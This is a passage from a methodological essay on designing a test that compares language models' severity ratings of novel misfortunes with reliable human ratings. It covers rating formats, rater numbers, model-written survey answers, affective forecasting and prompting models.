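The old pairs would still be useful for comparison. Suppose that people agree with each other about as much on the new, unpublished situations as on the old, published ones, but a model's ratings correlate with theirs at 0.85 on the old set and only 0.65 on the new one. The difference may reflect what the model has learned from the published set. The tester can check whether the new situations are simply harder for models by giving both sets to an older model whose training cutoff came before either.

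## Collecting human ratings that are reliable

Before a tester can compare a model with people, people have to rate the new situations, and a second group's average ratings must nearly match the first's. That agreement is probably harder to get for the letters than for divorce, because people don't already share an opinion about false letters. Part of the difficulty depends on how the tester asks for the ratings.

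### Five ways to ask

| Format | Question about the letters | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered scale | How grave is this, from 0 to 100? | Raters use the numbers alike, and every ten-point step means the same |
| Magnitude estimation | If losing a job counts as 50, what does this count as? | Raters agree about the reference event and can judge proportions |
| Paired comparison | Which is graver, the letters or the affair? | Any two situations can go on one line from mild to grave |
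| Best-worst choice | Which of these four is the gravest, and which the mildest? | The same, and raters can keep four texts in mind |
| Trade-off | How many years of life, or how much money, would he give up to undo this? | Raters value years or money alike, and the harm is something one could exchange |

A numbered scale is quick to answer and shows the level of gravity as well as the order. But two people who find a situation equally grave may rate it 60 and 80 because one saves the high numbers for deaths. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* argues, more fundamentally, that ratings treat preferences as measurable amounts when they aren't. These problems matter less to a tester who only wants the order of the situations, though averaging the ratings still assumes equal distances between points on the scale.

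In magnitude estimation, all raters compare events with the same reference event, such as marriage on the life-events scale. In the 2021 update, marriage had a score of 50 and the maximum was 100, so nobody could rate an event at more than twice marriage. The method also needs raters to see the reference event in roughly the same way. Wallace and colleagues found that personal experience had no undue influence on the ratings. That is reassuring for familiar events, but a strange situation may have too little in common with the reference event for "twice as grave" to mean anything.

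Time trade-offs come from health research. If someone thinks ten years with an illness are worth the same as eight years in full health, the illness gets a utility of 8/10, or 0.8. This makes sense for a lasting condition that a treatment could remove. The man can't give up two years of his life to make the letters real, so the question adds an impossible bargain to an already odd situation. Using money instead has other problems, because ten thousand pounds means less to a rich rater than to a poor one, and some people will refuse to put a price on a brother.

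When raters compare situations instead of scoring them, it doesn't matter if some would reserve high scores for deaths. But comparing every pair takes many judgments. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* gives the example of 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs but need only 50 best-worst choices. A rater who picks the gravest and the mildest of four situations settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The same paper cites Kiritchenko and Mohammad's finding that best-worst choices about words and phrases were more reliable than ratings on a short labelled scale, both between groups and for one person over time.

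Ranking a whole set would give even more information, but *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, describes it as more demanding. It also seems less reliable. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) report three experiments in which the two methods produced similar preferences, but people repeated their best-worst choices more consistently, even a few minutes later.

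Best-worst choice therefore looks like the best main method for strange situations, but it has a serious gap, because the scores only show where an item stands relative to the others. *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* illustrates this with a firm that has scored its advertising slogans and still doesn't know whether any of them is acceptable. Likewise, raters shown four trivial misfortunes must still choose one as the gravest. A separate group can fill the gap by rating the same situations from 0 to 100. The sets should also mix novel and familiar situations about equally, since raters may choose a lone strange story among three ordinary ones just because it stands out.

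### Best-worst choice in UtilityBench

The closest large example is *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to score language models by how much harm their mistakes would do. This required a harm rating for each of 15,000 questions, from school mathematics to medicine. The judges were language models from several companies. Given four questions at a time, they chose which would lead to the most harm, and which to the least, if an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer.

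To check them, Lei and colleagues gave 1,500 of the questions to 25 master's and doctoral students. They made 1,500 sets of four and showed each set to three students, or 180 sets per student and about 12 judgments per question. They turned the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. As with the Elo ratings of moral acts, a bigger gap between two scores means a more predictable winner. Unlike Elo, the model fits all the choices at once, so their order doesn't matter.

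The students' ranking of the 1,500 questions correlated with the models' pooled ranking at 0.71. Agreement rose as Lei and colleagues pooled judgments from more students or models. Individual students often judged the same mistake differently, but a common ranking emerged with enough students.

Some of the 0.71 correlation between people's and models' scores could come from easy contrasts, such as a wrong drug dose mattering more than a wrong quiz answer. To check this, Lei and colleagues sorted the questions into 38 groups by source and by whether they had an answer, then shuffled the models' scores within each group 9,999 times. No shuffle reached 0.71, so people and models also agreed to some extent about questions of the same kind. The test doesn't show how strong that agreement was. The correlation also doesn't show how closely a second group of students would have matched the first,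 which a tester needs to know to judge whether the human ratings are reliable.

Lei and colleagues also convert the scores into costs, which run from 0.07 to 104.7, with the middle question at 2. A gravity test shouldn't do this, because the scores reflect how consistently judges choose one item over another. If every judge thinks the letters are only slightly graver than the affair, the letters still win every time and get a far higher score.

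### How many raters a situation needs

Reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that would recur with new raters. (It doesn't show that the ratings are right, which is a separate problem.) It increases with the number of raters, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the reliability of a single rater, which is the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same situations. Suppose, using invented values, that *r* is 0.40 for familiar events and 0.15 for novel ones. With 20 raters, the average rating of familiar events has a reliability of 20 × 0.40 / (1 + 19 × 0.40) = 8 / 8.6, or 0.93.

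| Raters per situation | Familiar events (*r* = 0.40) | Novel situations (*r* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 76 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The novel situations need about 76 raters each to be as reliable as the familiar ones are with 20. If the tester used 20 for both, a model would probably match the human ratings less closely on the novel situations simply because the average ratings there are noisier. The analysis can correct for this noise, but it is better to reduce it by using more raters.

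The extra raters are affordable. A test with 100 familiar and 100 novel situations needs 2,000 ratings for the familiar ones and 7,600 for the novel ones, or 9,600 in total. If each person rates 40 short texts in 20 minutes, the test needs 240 people working a total of 80 hours. At $15 an hour, that costs $1,200 before the recruitment company's fees.

Low single-rater reliability doesn't always mean that people are confused. It also depends on how much the situations differ:

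*r* = variance between situations / (variance between situations + variance between raters of the same situation)

If the situations' averages have a standard deviation of 20 points and the variance between raters is 600, *r* is 400 / (400 + 600) = 0.40. If the situations are about equally grave and the standard deviation is only 10, *r* falls to 100 / (100 + 600) = 0.14, even though the raters disagree no more than before. Novel and familiar situations should therefore cover the same range of gravity.

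The moral scenarios that Schröder and colleagues reworded suggest how large the drop might be. The spreads they report give an *r* of about 0.77 for the originals and 0.26 for the rewordings. If the originals had the narrower range of the rewordings, their *r* would fall to 0.40. The rest of the drop comes from people disagreeing more about the unusual versions. Those people were judging ethics, so the tester still needs a pilot to find *r* for gravity. About 30 people rating 40 situations would give a rough value.

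Best-worst choices give no single rating to put into the formula, so the tester can split the raters into two random halves, compute a full set of scores from each half, and correlate the two sets. If they correlate at 0.80, the formula with *k* = 2 gives a reliability of 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89, for the scores from all raters combined.

### Why people disagree

Suppose one rater gives the letters 90 and another gives them 40. The second may have misread the text and thought that the brother wrote the letters. A comprehension question after the rating will catch this. Mistakes are common even when the text is plain. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) put an easy multiple-choice question after an explanatory paragraph in a survey about drones, and 9% of the respondents they had no reason to suspect of cheating got it wrong. At that rate, about seven of 76 raters would answer incorrectly.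 The tester can discard those raters' ratings of that situation and keep their ratings of the others, but if a third of the raters get the question wrong, the text needs rewriting.

Both raters may also have understood the text but filled in different details. The text doesn't explain why the neighbours wrote the letters. Someone who imagines them pitying a lonely man is rating a different situation from someone who imagines them reading his replies aloud and laughing. Lei and colleagues describe the same difficulty with wrong answers, where each judge had to decide what would plausibly happen next before deciding how bad it was. A tester can find these differences by asking raters to describe in a sentence or two what they pictured. To confirm that a detail matters, the tester can add it to the text and ask new raters. If the new ratings are much closer together when the text says the neighbours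 meant well, the missing motive caused much of the disagreement.

Raters may also picture the same events but care about different things. One thinks being deceived is the worst thing that can happen to a person, and another thinks eleven years of comforting letters were worth it. More raters will make the average steadier but won't remove this disagreement, and the tester should report it instead of treating it as noise. Asking the same people again helps identify it, because someone who answers 90 in both March and April has an opinion, while someone who drops from 90 to 55 may not have much of one. Since a person may imagine the same details both times, the tester still needs the written explanations to distinguish differences in values from differences in imagined details.

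Repeated ratings of moral dilemmas give some idea of how stable such opinions are. In one study, 288 people, nearly all of them British, read six stories and rated whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, then rated the same stories again about a week later. Their two ratings of the same story correlated at 0.66 on average, which means that roughly two-thirds of the disagreement between people lasted the week. About half of the ratings changed, typically by nearly two points on a seven-point scale, and one in seven switched between approval and disapproval. In a third session, people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the stories or discussing them accounted for only about 17% of the shifts.

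Changes like these make a single rater less reliable, but if they go in both directions, they mostly cancel out in an average of 76 people. Gravity ratings could be more or less stable than judgments about sacrificing someone, and their stability will be harder to test fairly. Between the first two sessions on the dilemmas, the characters got new names so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories. New names won't stop raters from recognising a situation that involves eleven years of forged letters, and a rater who remembers answering 80 may just repeat it. Leaving several weeks between sessions and mixing the repeats with new situations would help.

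*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, and showed them some of the same pairs again in later sessions. It examines whether changes in their answers were related to how long they took, how many differences there were between the patients, or how hard they found the choice. Similar measures would be useful to record in a gravity test. If raters mostly change their answers about situations they call difficult, a model's errors on those situations should count for less.

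### Who rates, and what it may cost them

Seventy-six British raters give a stable British average, but the formula treats raters as interchangeable, so it doesn't predict what people elsewhere would say. The 25 students who judged the UtilityBench questions aren't a representative sample of people in general.

Within one country, differences between groups of raters look manageable. Wallace and colleagues recruited people to match the United Kingdom's mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and they describe several earlier comparisons between groups. In Miller and Rahe's update, women's ratings of life events were on average 17% higher than men's. Muhlenkamp and colleagues' 41 raters, aged 65 to 84, also rated most events higher than the original sample did, but ranked them in a similar order. Hobson and colleagues found only very small differences by age, gender and income among 3,122 Americans.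 A best-worst task would help here because a general tendency to give high numbers would not affect the results.

People in different cultures may rank the situations in a different order. In a place where a missing man's brother has to support the missing man's wife and farm his land, false news that he is alive could harm the family far more than it comforts them. Marriage, the reference event, can also cause problems because it may mean moving in with a husband's parents in one country and signing a form in another. Wallace and colleagues mention a similar criticism of Christmas, which is on the 1967 list.

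The practical approach is to recruit a full group of raters in each of several countries, have local people translate the texts and check that translation has not made any of them stranger, and calculate reliability separately for each country. If each group's reliability is 0.93 but the average ratings from two countries correlate at only 0.60, the countries disagree, and a pooled average would describe neither. The tester would then compare each model with each country's ratings.

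All the raters will read about misfortune, some for 20 minutes at a stretch. The familiar situations used as controls may upset them more than the invented ones, because someone in a group of 240 has probably learned about an affair recently. Raters should know what kinds of events they will read about before they agree to take part. They should be free to skip a text or leave with full pay. The session should mix mild situations with grave ones, end with a mild one and include details of where to find support.

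Skipping can distort the results, though. People with a missing relative are the most likely to skip the letters, and they might have given them the gravest ratings. Barring these people from the start would distort the results in the same way, and nobody could detect it. The tester should record how many people skip each situation and treat the average rating with caution where many do.

### Answers written by language models

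Raters who find the letters tedious can ask a chatbot how to rate them. This spoils any survey, but is especially harmful here because the tester would be comparing language models with each other instead of with people.

In an earlier example, people rated the letters 80 and the mild version, the birthday cards, 10, while a model rated them 55 and 35. If 8% of the "human" ratings came from that model, the human averages would change little, to 78 and 12. If 84% did, the averages would become 59 and 31, and the model would seem to match people almost perfectly even though it had missed most of the difference between the two situations. High reliability wouldn't rule this problem out, because answers from one model tend to resemble each other and would probably raise reliability.

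In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran their drone survey on two websites that pay people to answer questions. They flagged respondents who admitted to using a language model, copied a question and pasted in outside text, or pasted something into every open-ended answer. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific, a site aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. Nobody knows for certain which answers a model wrote, and some of the people flagged may only have been tidying their grammar.

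Other researchers have also reported many answers written by language models. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that found evident signs of language models in up to 45% of submissions. One respondent wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing model-generated ones. About one in seven of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without marking them.

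Programs that complete a whole survey on their own seem to be much rarer so far. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten companies. An automatic check flagged 11% to 16% of those from Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer everywhere else. These figures are compatible with Xu and Malkin's, which count people who paste in answers. The flagged respondents did badly on the questions, while the chatbots the researchers tried did better than people on nearly every measure. This suggests that the flagged respondents were old-fashioned scripts.

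In a trial, a detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and all 124 completed by humans. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific made the detector, paid for the study and employs its lead author. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't let them use the tool. He showed in 2025 that chatbots could take online surveys undetected. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and others overstate the danger chatbots pose to such surveys. Two of these five researchers have worked for Prolific or advised it.

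These programs are getting harder to detect from their writing. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily spotted careless use of a chatbot, but did little better than guessing when a program played a consistent invented person throughout a survey. Behaviour was more revealing than wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents.

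Finishing a survey quickly isn't a useful sign that someone used a language model. The respondents Xu and Malkin suspected of using one took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though that difference could be chance. A harmless open question worked better. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other respondents did.

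Asking people not to use AI may help. None of the 50 Prolific respondents who were asked were flagged, compared with 4 of the 50 who weren't, but a difference that small could be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the apparent use of models, but 29% of the answers were then useless, such as "yes" to an open question. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a short first study, then inviting only the people who gave good data to the main one. A gravity test could use familiar events in the first study and show the novel situations only to those who return, which would also keep the unpublished texts away from the people most likely to paste them into a chatbot.

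Written explanations show what raters imagined, but they are also the part of the task that people most want to have a language model do for them. It may be enough to ask each person to explain two or three of their 40 ratings. The tester could also have 30 people rate some of the situations in a supervised room without phones. If the online averages are consistently closer to the models' ratings than the supervised averages are, some of the online raters have probably been asking a model.

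## Whether people can judge a situation nobody has lived through

Suppose 76 people rate the letters at 80 on average. They all understood the text, none of them asked a chatbot, and a second group gives almost the same average. The rating is reliable, but it could still be wrong about how grave the situation is for the man. None of the raters has ever discovered that their neighbours spent eleven years impersonating a lost brother, so they all have to imagine it, and they can all make the same mistake. For instance, the experts who estimated post-traumatic stress from interviews agreed far more closely with each other than with the people interviewed.

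Nobody can check the letters directly, but researchers have compared what people expect with what they experience for misfortunes that do happen, such as breakups, career failures and disabilities.

### Forecasting one's own feelings

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas how happy they were, from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a breakup also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, averaging 3.89. The 36 students who had been through a breakup in the past two months averaged 5.42, about the same as the current happiness of the 194 (5.27).

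The forecasters may have imagined being left, while some of the 36 had chosen to leave. Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied tenure, a permanent post that almost every assistant professor wants. Current assistant professors predicted that their happiness over the next five years would average 5.90 if they got tenure and 3.42 if they didn't. Among people who had had a tenure decision in the past five years, those with tenure reported 5.24 and those without it 4.71. The forecasters expected a gap of about 2.5 points, but the reported gap was about 0.5. Only seven people were in the group without tenure, so the real gap could be much larger.

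Several of Gilbert and colleagues' explanations would apply to the letters. People picture one version of an event and forget the others. "Going blind", for instance, covers both a slow decline and a sudden injury during a rescue from a fire. People also concentrate on the event and overlook everything else in the person's life, an error called focalism. And they underrate how actively people reinterpret a bad event to feel better about it, which the paper's title calls "immune neglect". A rater may picture the man alone with a box of forged letters, and leave out his job, his children and the story he will eventually tell himself about what the neighbours meant by it.

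Part of the error may come from how the question is worded. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine, Lench and colleagues asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won (*Accuracy and Artifact*, 2012). After he won, some students rated how happy they were in general, and others rated how happy they were about his victory. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, had predicted a happiness of about 3 out of 9. Those asked the general question were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, while those asked about the victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted.

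Across supporters of both candidates, forecasts correlated with later feelings at 0.89 for the victory and 0.30 for happiness in general. The 0.89 overstates the students' forecasting skill, because they could achieve most of that accuracy just by knowing which candidate they supported. But a second experiment supports the point about wording. When students had to predict how happy they would feel "in general" after an election, at least 75% of them took the question to be about the election.

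Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that Levine and colleagues' review of earlier research had left out contrary studies and misclassified others. The two groups also disagreed about how much people overestimate the strength of their future feelings. When people reported their feelings about an event right after it, Levine and colleagues calculated an average overestimate of roughly zero, while Wilson and Gilbert calculated 0.50 standard deviations.

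Levine and colleagues answered with a new experiment in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted that the full article would make them feel bad, rating the feeling 4.92 out of 9. People who read the full article reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. Another group read it and then watched a neutral video for two minutes before reporting 2.93. Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness, but they disagree about how well people predict the feeling the event causes.

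Someone who gives the letters a gravity rating of 80 may mean that the discovery is terrible whenever the man thinks about it. That could be true even if he is enjoying most of his days a year later.

An error that adds ten points to every situation would also do little harm, because the order would stay the same. The newest evidence on order is fairly encouraging, and suggests that people know roughly which of their days will be bad. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 69 people spent two weeks naming each morning the thing they were least looking forward to, predicting how it would make them feel, and reporting in the evening how they had felt. They overestimated their negative feelings by only 0.16 of a point on a five-point scale. When they predicted feeling a point worse than usual, they felt about half a point worse. But these were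 ordinary unpleasant events, and most of them had presumably happened to the same people before.

One known error could change how people rank situations. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists the "region-beta paradox", in which intense feelings fade faster than mild ones, possibly because only a serious blow prompts people to act. The man might confront his neighbours over the letters, move away and recover, whereas a husband who suspects an affair might live with the suspicion for decades. In that case, raters who thought only of the first week would wrongly rank the man's situation as worse.

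### What patients report and what the public expects

Disability provides the best-known examples of this mismatch. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate or serious, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders seemed to think such lives undesirable. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, gives a starker comparison. Among people paralysed by a high spinal cord injury, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency staff expected that of life with such an injury. (The sheet is a compilation by Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, so the selection of figures is hardly neutral.)

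Patients don't always rate health conditions more favourably than the public does. In 2000, De Wit and colleagues reviewed studies comparing the two groups' ratings. Patients' ratings were more favourable in 23 studies and less favourable in two, and 11 studies found no difference.

Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* reports that the disability paradox didn't hold up in long-term data, because people with milder disabilities and more money had a better quality of life. This later result counts mainly against a careless version of the paradox, in which severity makes no difference, and less against Albrecht and Devlieger. It compares disabled people with one another, and a severe disability can make life worse than a mild one does while still leaving it much better than outsiders suppose.

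It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the lives themselves and how much from the way people use the rating scale. *It must be awful for them*, a study co-written by the decision researcher Peter Ubel, points out that a rater has to both judge the condition and decide what the scale means. Its results suggest that the rater's perspective and the context of the task both affect the answer. Somebody who has spent a year in hospital may reserve the bottom of the scale for things a healthy person has never thought of. Patients may also have lowered their hopes. If the man in the letters story reports that he is content because he no longer expects to trust anybody, few people would conclude that the discovery did him no harm.

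Health services can't wait for this to be settled, because they need numbers to decide which treatments to fund. Kahneman (2008) noted in a lecture that Britain, like most places, asks the public to value states of health, even though the public's answers differ substantially from patients'. ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014), a notice from a health economics society, adds that the difference depends on the health problem. This is a problem for a gravity test, because subtracting a fixed number can't remove a gap that varies between conditions, and such a gap may also change the order in which the conditions rank.

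### Experiences that nobody can imagine in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that in some cases there is a more basic problem than biased forecasts. Her main example is the choice to have a child. People usually make it by imagining life with and without a child and asking which they would prefer. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a choice made this way isn't rational, whatever they decide.

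She argues that some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that nobody can know what they are like without having them. Some are also personally transformative, meaning that they change what a person most cares about. A would-be parent can't know what parenthood will feel like, and even if they could, they would be judging it by preferences that parenthood may replace.

In her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul imagines Dracula offering someone the chance to become a vampire. His minions think the choice is easy, but they judge it by a vampire's preferences, so their enthusiasm may be no guide to how a human should value the change.

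Paul writes about people choosing for themselves, whereas someone who rates the letters has nothing to choose. Her doubt about imagination still applies if the rater picks a number by imagining the man's life from the inside. It applies most strongly to the version with the pen that gives its holder the brother's memories, because nobody knows what it is like to have another person's childhood memories. It applies less to the plain letters story, because raters have told lies, believed lies and waited for news, though perhaps never on this scale.

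Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) base their main reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* on this sort of resemblance. An unfamiliar experience usually has something in common with familiar ones, so a person can know partly what it is like, often well enough to say how likely it is to be good or bad. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the letters deserve a rating of about 40, a 50% chance of 70 and a 30% chance of 90. The expected rating is 0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 70, and the rater can give it without claiming to know what the discovery is like.

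Another reply is that people can rely on what others have told them, a possibility the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions. That works for parenthood, but nobody can report on a situation that nobody has lived through. Human raters can therefore judge it only by its resemblance to known situations, as a language model must. If Paul is right about a particular item, the human average has no better basis than the model's answer, and the tester should drop the item instead of scoring it.

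Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tried to test Paul's claim with existing data. They sorted forecasting studies by whether the event was transformative, such as a serious illness, or ordinary, such as a football game. If transformative events are harder to imagine, forecasts about them should be less accurate. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative events and 0.70 for ordinary ones.

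The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Only four of the 48 studies concerned transformative events, too few to estimate an average to two decimal places. The statistical test that Mathony and Messerli used to declare the two errors equivalent treats participants rather than studies as the sample, which makes the result seem far more certain. They also measured value by happiness ratings, which they defend at length but Paul could reject. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that people predict their feelings about dramatic events less accurately than their feelings about football.

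### Three possible answers to the same question

Defining gravity by people's ratings leaves open whose ratings count, and there are at least three candidates:

- The popular answer is what the average person would say after reading the text.
- The considered answer is what a person would say who knew the relevant facts and had thought them over.
- The lived answer is how bad the situation would be for the person in it.

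The same answer from a model can be right by one of these standards and badly wrong by another. The values for the letters in this table are invented.

| Target | Value | Model A answers 78 | Model B answers 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular answer | 80 | 2 too low | 33 too low |
| Considered answer | 65 | 13 too high | 18 too low |
| Lived answer, after a year | 45 | 33 too high | 2 too high |

A tester who collects ordinary ratings will conclude that Model A understands the situation and Model B doesn't. Yet Model B might be the better adviser for the man if it has learned from thousands of memoirs that people recover from betrayal faster than they expect. GPT-5's judgments of the board games likewise differed from people's because they were closer to perfect play. Model B might also have reached 47 because it missed the point of the letters, and the tester can't determine which explanation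 is right from the number alone.

If a model estimated happiness two months after a breakup at 3.9, it would match the forecasts of students in the breakup study who had never been through one, whereas an estimate of 5.4 would match the students who had.

People who have lived through a situation may judge it differently depending on when they are asked. In a second study, Moeck and colleagues asked 209 people how negative they expected to feel over the coming week, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average forecast was about 40. Participants' ratings during the week averaged 24, but those who looked back at the end of the week gave it an average of 32. Similarly, a man who rereads his brother's letters may remember the year as miserable even if most of its days felt ordinary. A tester would have to decide whether to use ratings made at the time or from memory, and how long after the discovery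 to ask.

For a novel situation, the popular answer is the only one of the three that a tester can collect directly. It is a sensible main target if the tester labels it as popular opinion and asks raters and models the same question. Someone could, without contradiction, answer 80 when asked "How grave would most people say this is?" and 45 when asked "How bad will this be for him in a year?"

### Getting closer to the considered and lived answers

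In the 1970s the sociologists George Brown and Tirril Harris faced a related difficulty when they studied whether bad events bring on depression. A depressed person may describe any event as a disaster, so the researchers could not rely on the person's own rating. Their interviewers asked at length about the circumstances, such as what the person had planned, how much money they had and who could help. A trained panel then heard the case without learning how the person had reacted, and rated how threatening the event would be for most people in those circumstances. An unplanned pregnancy could therefore get different ratings for a woman with a secure home and a woman about to lose hers. The panel compared each case with earlier ones to keep its ratings consistent.

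This method is suited to getting the considered answer, and it would make the author supply details that the short test items leave out. The panel would want to know whether the man lives alone, whether the neighbours are his only friends, and whether he turned down a job abroad in case his brother came home. But the method partly relies on comparison with earlier cases, and a new situation has none like it. A panel that copied the rating of the most similar earlier case would be making the same mistake that the test is meant to detect in models.

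Training also makes raters agree with each other, but they can agree without being accurate. In *Measuring the Severity of Negative and Traumatic Events*, raters scored more than 1,100 people's written accounts of bad events in three ways: against a standard scale of stressful events, against the other accounts, and by the effects on six areas of life. The three scores agreed closely in all four groups of people, but they didn't track the severity of post-traumatic stress symptoms in any group. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, since two people can suffer the same loss and only one of them become ill. But the three scores may agree only because they all reflect an outsider's view.

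A tester can get closer to the answer of someone who has lived through the situation by recruiting people who have been through something similar. For the letters, these might be relatives of missing people, or people who fell in love online with somebody who didn't exist. They know things that other raters have to guess, such as whether the deception still matters after five years. But their ratings have the same problems as patients' ratings, including faulty memory and a different idea of what 80 means. Even these raters can only make a better-informed guess about a truly novel situation. If somebody's experience is close enough to settle how grave the letters are, other people have probably had it too and written about it, so the situation isn't novel.

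Getting ordinary raters to think for longer is cheaper, and helps them give a considered answer. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues describe, football fans wrote out how they would spend the days after a big game before predicting how they would feel. This reduced their overestimates but didn't remove them. Simply asking more questions also changed predictions. Students predicted an average general happiness of 4.33 out of 9 after a disappointing exam grade, but 5.14 if they first said how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. A gravity test could do the same by first asking how bad the discovery would be when the man thinks about it, and then how bad his life would be a year later.

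Group discussion is riskier, because one confident speaker can persuade everyone to give the same rating. If the tester uses it, raters should give one private rating before the discussion and another after it. The first can count towards the popular answer and the second towards the considered one.

The spread of ratings is useful mostly for the popular answer. If half the raters give the letters 95 and the other half give 55, a model that answers with the average, 75, doesn't match a typical person. The spread is much less useful for the lived answer, because it measures how much raters disagree, not how differently the situation would affect people. In the breakup study, forecasts of happiness varied more (a standard deviation of 1.56) than the happiness of students who had recently been through a breakup (1.16).

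The familiar controls give the tester one way to check the ordinary raters' judgments. Many people have discovered an affair, so the tester can ask some of them how bad it was and compare their answers with those of the ordinary raters. If the public says 75 and the people who lived through it say 55, the public's rating of the letters may also be too high. The tester can't tell by how much, because the gap between patients' ratings and the public's differs from one illness to another.

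## Getting ratings from models and measuring agreement

After people have rated the letters and the other situations, a language model has to answer the same question under conditions as close to theirs as possible. Small changes in how a tester asks the question can change the model's ratings, and the usual way of comparing those ratings with people's can hide large errors.

### Asking the model

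The model gets the raters' instructions word for word, followed by one situation. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) used this approach to have models rate 9,600 combinations of a sentence and a question, one at a time, with the same wording that people had seen. If the human raters made best-worst choices, the model gets the same sets of four situations, and the tester calculates scores from its choices in the same way.

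Each situation needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model could rate it by comparing it with situations it has already rated. People make such comparisons when they rate 40 texts in a sitting, so their conditions still differ a little from the model's. To find out whether this difference matters, the tester can also give the model some lists of 40 situations in random order.

The tester should switch off web search and any memory of past conversations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web repeatedly before answering medical exam questions. On one older set of questions, the main agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of them online. It got 98% of the questions right when it had found the answer, and 84% when it had found only sites likely to host the test.

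A search could distort the result even though nobody has posted a rating of the letters. The model could look up how people rate affairs, which would help it with the familiar controls but not with the novel situations. The tester might then mistake the difference in performance for a failure to extrapolate. A search could also pass the text of an unpublished item to another company.

Models answer with some randomness, so the tester should ask about each situation perhaps 20 times and average the answers. The tester should also try two or three wordings of the question, such as "how grave" and "how serious", to check whether the result depends on a single word. The test should be run with reasoning on and off, because reasoning brought models closer to people on the board games. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) varies reasoning separately from the number of rated examples in the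 prompt, so that the effect of one isn't mistaken for the effect of the other.

Some models may express sympathy for the man instead of giving a number. The tester can ask once more and, if the model still gives no number, record the answer as missing. The tester should count missing answers separately, because a model that rates only the situations that are easy for it will look better than it is.

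### Why rated examples can leak the answer

Testers often include a few items in the prompt with the ratings people gave them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, explains that such examples typically help a model answer in the right format and in line with what the user wants.

In a gravity test, rated examples in the prompt can also supply the answer. If the prompt includes the affair and its human rating of 75, the model can rate the letters near 75 because they involve another deception that lasted eleven years. It has then retrieved its answer from the prompt instead of the training text.

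Examples about unrelated subjects reveal less, but they still show how people use the scale. If the prompt rates a broken wrist at 50, a model that would have rated it 70 can lower all its ratings without understanding any situation better. *UDHRBench* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that judged whether answers were in line with human rights. Giving the models four examples mostly changed how strict they were and did little to help them tell good answers from bad ones.

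The effect of giving models examples varies in size. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), models that scored the quality of answers agreed best with the reference scores when they had eight examples. But in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, GPT-4o's agreement with the average human rating was 0.85 without examples and 0.84 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement. For judgments of severity, leaving out the examples may reduce agreement only slightly, if at all.

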